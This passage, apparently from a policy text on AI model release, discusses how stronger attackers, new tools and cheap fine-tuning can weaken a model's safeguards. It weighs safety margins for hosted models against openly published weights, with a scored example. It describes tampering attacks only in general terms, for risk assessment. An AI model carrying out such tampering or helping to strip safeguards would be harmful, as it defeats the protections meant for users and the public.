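A stronger attacker can expose weaknesses that older ones missed, as copies of Gemini 4 Argon did when they attacked that model. A new tool can supply knowledge that the developer filtered out of the weights. A cheaper fine-tuning method can let many more people carry out an attack, even if the tampered model is no more capable.

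A host can release a model with a small safety margin if it watches for these changes and is ready to act on them. A publisher needs a larger margin because it cannot withdraw the weights after a bad result. In the first example, the new model scored 62 after an attack. If the developer's limit is 70 and better attacks might add 10 points within a year, a host could still launch the model and restrict it later, but a publisher should withhold the weights.

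New tests can also support a more open release. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model may become less risky as defences around it improve. A developer that has kept its weights private can then repeat the comparison and publish the weights if the result supports release.
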